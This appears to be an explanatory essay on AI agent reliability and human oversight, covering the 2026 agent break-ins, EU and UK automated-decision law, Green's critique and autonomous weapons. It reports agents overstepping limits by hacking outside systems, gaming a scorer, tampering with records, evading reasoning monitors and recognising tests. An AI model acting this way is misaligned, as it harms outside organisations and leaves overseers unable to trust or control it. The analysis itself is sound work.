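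The best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also describes average success. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

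A 50% success rate is fine for comparing models, but few people would leave an agent alone with an important job at that rate. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of work, the probability of finishing a task of *t* hours would be 0.5^(t/27), or 80% for a task of about 9 hours and 99% for one of about 23 minutes. Real failure rates are not constant, so these figures are rough, but a 27-hour horizon clearly doesn't mean an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours.

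Everyday work also seems harder for agents than tests are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming. The writer Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

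Naam is probably right about messy work, though OpenAI's success rates are estimates and its tasks differ from METR's. METR's own results also support this view. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much better on tasks where a computer could check the answer, such as formal proofs.

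### A hundred steps in a row

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, its chance of completing a 100-step job correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, assuming errors are independent. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

| Steps in the job | Clean runs without a check | Clean runs with the check |
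|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A checker that catches nine in ten errors lets the agent work ten times as long with the same chance of success. The calculation is the same whether the checker is a person, a second model or a program that runs tests. But a person looking for one error in a hundred steps, hour after hour, would be unlikely to keep catching nine in ten.

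Real errors are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that a job succeeds. If 99 runs in 100 were perfect and the other went wrong at every step, the agent would be right on 99% of steps, and 99% of its jobs would succeed, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Agents also notice and correct some of their own mistakes. However, one misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step, even if the agent performs each one well.

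A checker can also miss errors because it shares the agent's mistaken assumptions. Suppose half of an agent's errors are careless slips, which the checker always catches, and the other half come from a shared assumption, which it never catches. The error rate then falls only to 0.5%, and the chance of a clean run is 61%. A second copy of the same model is likely to share the agent's assumptions, and the shared failures in HumanSightBench suggest that another developer's model may share them too.

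The calculation also treats all errors alike, although an agent that misspells a file name does much less damage than one that deletes a customer database.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and data while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products.

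About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and some private data. Agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

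Much of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible because of flaws the test's makers had not noticed. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead.

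METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing.

People had several chances to notice what was happening:

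| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how far it went |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage through heavy activity | Security staff opened an incident and later rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board |
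| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, link its agents to the break-in and announce this |

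The agents did their assigned job unreliably but were alarmingly effective at an attack that nobody had asked them to carry out. They also behaved inconsistently. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused, one calling it "clearly unethical". About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, though some may have finished before it began.

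The safety failure was mostly caused by poor design. The agents had no good way to stop when a task was impossible, and the isolation failed while other safeguards were off. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. If that holds in real use, the choice of safeguards matters far more than small improvements to the model.

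The investigators also had trouble supervising. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say any important removals were disclosed. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They did try to tamper with their own records, mainly to fool the scorer.

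### The systems that Claude models entered

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such cases. In August it found a fourth, from January. In all four, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

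| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
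| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised that this was wrong |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic studied the first three by rerunning the models from different points in the record and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 did not behave meaningfully differently when it saw clearer signs that the systems were real, and it backed off only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, which had originally stopped on its own, kept attacking in most of the reruns. Someone who had seen only the original run might have thought it could be relied on to stop.

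Anthropic first said that these cases were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. Mythos 5 was much more likely to read the same evidence as real when it saw each piece separately than it had been during the task. Anthropic now calls the models reckless and describes their reasoning as biased, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

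The misconfigured connection explains how Claude got out, but not why it behaved as it did afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions there.

Here too people were slow to notice. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months, and Anthropic's first search missed it because the AI agents doing the search overlooked some of the records. The company's tests before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 case, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did better, but they took the harmful action only after stating, correctly,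 that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows what they would do in a real one.

### When the aim is wrong

Greater reliability makes an agent safer only when the agent is doing the right job. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 the agent tries a harmful shortcut that takes 100 successful steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 37% of these attempts succeed, so about 4 in every 10,000 runs cause harm. At 99.9% per step, 90% succeed, and about 9 in every 10,000 runs cause harm. The same improvement that makes the agent much better at its intended work more than doubles the harm. Developers can reduce the harm only by making such attempts rarer, limiting the damage an agent can do, or stopping it in time.

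Researchers disagree about how often a failing agent pursues a consistent wrong aim. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found models' errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Kinne objects that their method measures only how consistent a model's answers are on tests where the right answer is known, so it can't support advice on how to govern AI in open-ended work. The Hugging Face attack supports her caution, because although agents varied a good deal in whether they joined, hundreds worked towards the same wrong aim for days.

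A simple form of the wrong aim is reward hacking, in which a model looks for a way to get a high score without really doing the task. Gray Swan measured how often models cheated in this way across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

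If a 0.8% rate held independently for each task, the best model would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because the test was designed to provoke cheating. The differences between models are more informative, because they suggest developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The UK AI Security Institute found that cheating was unrelated to how capable a model was, and its researchers think training methods are responsible, CyberScoop reports. When users challenged the models about breaking rules, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

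A low cheating rate in a test does not guarantee a low rate at work, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI's documents report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic has warned that safety scores can also shift with small choices in test design, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice, according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

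The problem also occurs in real use, not only in tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. Nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, so, as with Tesla's crashes, it is impossible to calculate how often this happens.

Developers therefore have to argue from indirect evidence that their agents are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned.

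METR reviewed this argument in October 2026, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models' misalignment was probably low, but their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked only for minor changes.

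If METR is right, these models are fairly safe mostly because they would fail if they attempted anything catastrophic. That protection weakens as agents become more capable.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a general rule in the title of their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a year before the break-ins. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents later attacked. They rank systems by how much the model decides, from one that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code by itself. The user gives up some control at each step up, and they argue that the risks to people grow accordingly. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. They prefer agents that leave some control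 with people.

Their ranking compares the risks that could arise at each level of automation, not accident rates. More automation doesn't always cause more harm. Waymo's cars, for example, injure fewer people than human drivers do. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a Waymo car only drives, whereas an agent that writes its own code can do things nobody planned for. The incidents of 2026 support that reply, but they are less clear evidence for a ban, because better isolation, a way for agents to give up on impossible tasks and the ordinary safeguards might have prevented most of the harm.

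*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes a similar argument but defines "fully autonomous" AI as AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous by that definition when it broke into other companies' systems, because it was still pursuing the goal its testers had set. A ban on only that kind of autonomy would not have covered those cases.

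*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, much as Johnson and his colleagues separated what a machine can do from what people allow it to do. The same agent could then need approval to send a payment but not to sort a folder.

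### Approval at machine speed

People don't keep approving an agent's every action for long, although that role seems to be the natural compromise. Anthropic's February 2026 study found experienced users watching its coding agent instead of approving each action. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

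It is hard for a person to check an agent's requests one by one. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will let through one dangerous action every five days on average. Someone who reads every request carefully will find nothing wrong for days at a time, which is how automation bias and fading attention begin. A request can also look harmless by itself and be dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier.

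No one can directly supervise larger numbers of agents. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents, the first stage picked out 9.2 million for a closer look. Anthropic had Claude review these, which would have taken one person nearly 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each.

The speed of AI agents is a further problem. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines by the next day. OpenAI now has monitors that automatically alert its staff. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

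A system that automatically stops an AI agent would be fully automated but would support human control, like the emergency braking in a car. The decision to stop is narrow, and stopping an agent is usually much safer than stopping a car in traffic, although it can leave a job half finished. Frequent false alarms would make such a system expensive, and staff might then be tempted to turn it off.

Both companies have tested whether their monitors would have caught the incidents:

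- **OpenAI** says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.
- **Anthropic** reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main ones.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, because the companies already knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

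One of Anthropic's other monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that there was no real harm. The monitor and the model made the same mistake, as in the 100-step example, where shared mistakes made the check much less useful. A monitor that looks only at an agent's actions and ignores its explanations should be harder to mislead in this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, so monitors that rely on reasoning may become less useful over time.

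People can still make the slower decisions, such as what an agent may access, which of its actions can't be undone, and whether to restart it after a failure. Someone deciding on a restart has time to read the evidence, which nobody has for a command that runs in a second. In early July, OpenAI's staff had days to examine an outage that the agents had caused, but they restarted the tests without understanding it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

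## Does required human review make automated decisions trustworthy?

OpenAI wrote its own rules on who may stop or restart an agent. Lawmakers have written similar rules for automated decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Many of these laws require a person to take part in the decision or review it afterwards. Such a requirement makes decisions more trustworthy only if there is evidence that the reviewer catches errors or contributes something else that the software cannot.

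### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What counts as real human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, whose review is more than a token gesture |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products | People who can understand the system, override it and stop it |
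| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | In force since 5 February 2026 | Someone who reviews each decision before it takes effect and can change it, according to the regulator's draft guidance |

Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to step in.

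A company might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software decides. The EU's highest court made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

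The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

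A bank employee's signature therefore does not take a score outside Article 22 if employees nearly always follow the score. The court did not say how much independent judgement would be enough. Under its test, a more accurate score is more likely to count as an automated decision, because banks have good reason to follow it more closely. Article 22 restricts scores because of their influence on people's lives, and accuracy does not exempt them.

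The largest fine under Article 22 came in a simpler case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their income from Uber in the meantime. The French regulator, CNIL, pointed to the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions*, so the authorities did not have to judge whether a human review was good enough. Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

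The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would have rewritten Article 22. By March 2026, a draft of the member states' position had apparently dropped that part, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position in October, but they cannot negotiate with the European Parliament until it has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until then, Article 22 remains in force.

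### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concerns how companies build a system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders, police forces and welfare offices use. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. When police or others use software to identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

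These requirements are not yet binding. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that technical standards could be ready, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives both new dates. Nobody can know yet whether Article 14 will make reviewers better. Its instruction to stay aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much alone, since clinicians whom AI had misled denied in interviews that it had misled them.

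### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may take important decisions this way as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, whether a given arrangement counts as meaningful involvement.

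The regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), explained its reading of the term in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
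- take account of the data behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every person, so checking a sample or having helped to design the system is not enough.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process does not offer "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never took it.

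The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it questioned thought their recruitment software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was making them. In one case study, the software rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice read the green applications and rejected the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, although a person clicked on each one. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff cited in the paper, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

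The legal status of a rejection therefore depends on how much thought the manager gave it. Software can record a click, but it is harder to establish whether the manager considered the case. Timing gives some indication, because a manager who gets through 300 applications in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most of these policies assume, without proof, that people can do the oversight required of them. He collected 41 laws, proposed laws, official guidelines, court rulings and manuals on algorithms in government, and sorted them into three groups.

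| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a superficial human role |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | A Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies do not define it, and its usual ingredients do not improve decisions |

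The SCHUFA ruling has since closed part of the loophole in the top row, and the ICO's five criteria come close to defining "meaningful". The evidence on how well people can review automated decisions is a harder problem for the laws. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and a study in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches three times as often as the matches were right.

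American judges, by contrast, often disregard risk-score recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The rise in detention does not prove bad judgement, since a judge may know things the score leaves out, but the racial disparity is much harder to excuse.

Green's conclusion that the vast majority of the research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too sweeping. He mentions one exception himself, the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The 2024 meta-analysis also found gains where people were better than the AI. The evidence does support his more modest point that an agency should not assume its reviewers will help.

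To tell whether review is real, regulators sometimes look at how often reviewers disagree with the software. Under Dutch draft guidance from 2025, reviewers should have real authority to overrule the system and should use that authority, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A decision may count as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often, according to European and British guidance that Green surveyed.

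The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well someone reviews automated decisions. Suppose software gets 98 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer who wants to look independent overrides 10 of them. At best, the reviewer corrects both errors and reverses 8 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 98% to 92%. A reviewer who overrides only 2 might correct both errors, raising accuracy to 100%, or might reverse 2 correct decisions and miss both errors, lowering it to 96%. To tell these reviewers apart, an agency has to find out afterwards which overrides were correct.

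### How review can protect a bad system

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a questionable system look acceptable. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, but it allowed judges to consider the scores if they used their discretion. It also required the scores to come with a list of known concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

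Green finds this contradictory. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no use for it, and if it may, their freedom to ignore it does not resolve the doubts about its accuracy. A defender of the court could reply that appeal courts often uphold a result when a mistake made no difference to it, so the ruling need not mean that scores must never matter. But that does not help the next defendant, whose sentence the score might change.

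Even if reviewers caught every wrong match from a facial recognition system, the police could still use it to track people across a city. Green thinks good oversight would make such a system harder to oppose, because its critics could no longer point to its errors.

### Blame for the nearest person

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

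The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an accident takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the public blame fell on operators or pilots, although other people's designs had limited what they could understand and control.

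The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits the pattern, because investigators gave more weight to the operator's distraction than to the company's failings. But she was watching a video, so she deserved some of the blame, and the dispute is about how much. Elish's examples show how blame can go wrong but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the problem.

Laws that require a human reviewer can make it harder to hold the company responsible, because they link every mistake to a named person. Suppose a company's quota gives a manager 12 seconds to review each job application. The records will show who rejected each candidate, but perhaps not who set the quota. A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to record how much time, information and authority their reviewers have, and by holding companies responsible when these are inadequate.

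### Justifying the system first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in two stages before using it. He does not want governments to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone, or to ban algorithms altogether.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used at all. Some uses, which for Green would include facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden however well they worked. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most or all of the deciding, and Green warns that too much human involvement could then make decisions worse. In the other two cases, people should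 decide, using the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Developers would first test it on ordinary people in quick online experiments, then on the judges, social workers or officers who would use it. Once the system is in use, the agency would keep checking it, for instance by comparing overrides for people of different races.

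The second stage gives the public or an elected body the power to reject the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

There is still little evidence that the whole procedure works. The ICO's inquiry partly tests the assumption behind it, and the result favours Green, because employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores. But the newer rules have adopted little of his proposal. All five of the ICO's criteria concern the reviewer's timing, powers, training and attention, so a reviewer could meet every one and still make the decisions less accurate.

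The proposal has weaknesses too. A small council may lack the staff to judge a technical report, and a vendor can design an experiment that makes its system look good. Volunteers in an online test are also more alert than an official at the end of the working week. A fair trial would introduce the procedure in some agencies before others and compare how many bad systems each group adopted, how many good ones it rejected or delayed, and how many wrong decisions it made about people.

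### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human to decide even if reviewers never caught an error. A hard test of their reasons would be a welfare office whose software decides claims more accurately than its staff could. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a trained official, who would look at the case afresh within a week and could change the result.

*Somebody must answer for the decision.* The head of the office can do this without approving each claim, just as the maker of the eye-screening software accepted liability for its diagnoses. Adding a clerk to every case might weaken accountability by giving the office someone else to blame. The software therefore meets this demand if a specific person or organisation has agreed in advance to answer and pay for its errors. Where the law may punish someone, as in war or policing, a company's promise to pay is not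 enough.

The imaginary office has a good appeal process, but the right to a hearing is still hard to satisfy. Green points out that the person harmed by the decision has to start the appeal, and many people do not know that they can or lack the means. Suppose the software decides 100,000 claims and gets 1% wrong. If one in five of the 1,000 people affected appeals, and the official corrects 90% of those errors, 180 people get the right result and 820 do not. Some of the 820 may have gained from the mistake, but the rest have lost money they were due. The office could do better by automatically sending every refusal to an official.

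Appeals also take time. Someone whose loan application fails can wait a week for the answer, but an Uber driver loses a week's income while waiting, and no appeal can undo a wrongly arrested man's night in a cell. An appeal can replace a human decision-maker only if the decision does little harm before the appeal ends, or if it can be put on hold until then.

People are also entitled to reasons, and a machine might be better than a person at giving them. The welfare office could publish its rules and tell each claimant which of them decided the case. SCHUFA chose to withhold its weights to protect its trade secrets, and a law could forbid that. Officials often misreport their own reasons. Green cites research in which a risk score changed how decision-makers weighed a case without their noticing. But a computer-generated explanation is only useful if it describes what actually produced the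 decision.

Discretion is the best of the four reasons. Officials sometimes have to set a rule aside because it would be cruel or pointless in an unusual case. There is no fixed standard for measuring the accuracy of such decisions, so the software's excellent record is little evidence of how well it would make them. Green argued in 2022 that algorithms follow preset rules and cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Current language models can read a claimant's letter and respond to unusual details, which weakens that argument. But it remains unclear who has authorised them to make exceptions, and whose values they apply when they do.

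The appeal process can provide discretion for those who ask for it. But discretion can also do harm, as the judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants shows. Software could reasonably grant the clear claims and leave refusals and unusual cases to officials, with a record of every exception they make. The clearest argument for this is that wrongly granting a claim rarely harms the claimant, so the error costs public money and can usually wait for an audit.

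### Weapons

Weapons are the hardest case because the people they kill cannot appeal. Their errors can also kill civilians or the army's own side, as the Patriot system's did in 2003.

American policy allows autonomous weapons to fire without a person approving every shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and that judgement could consist of choosing where and when to switch the weapon on. Most such weapons need realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before use. Some supervised defences against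 sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval. The approval process resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, without the public vote.

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he conceded that the weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not restrict its lawful use of a product. It then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

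Amodei's objection is about reliability, so better models could remove it. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations while discounting evidence that the systems were real, which supports his objection for now. The Pentagon had a fair point about authority, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. That point, however, concerns who should set the limits, not whether the models would work. Manufacturers also often refuse to sell a product for a job they think it cannot do safely.

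Supporters of autonomous weapons have three good arguments. Missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each interception. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone that needs permission useless. A soldier who has seconds to approve a target on a screen may add little beyond formal approval. If software recognised civilians and friendly aircraft more accurately than frightened soldiers do, requiring soldiers to decide would cause more deaths.

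Opponents can reply that war lacks the tested limits and countable errors that made driverless taxis and eye tests work. An enemy deliberately changes the conditions and tries to deceive the software, and nobody may ever learn who the dead were. Every copy of a weapon would also share the same fault, so one mistake could recur across a whole front before anyone noticed.

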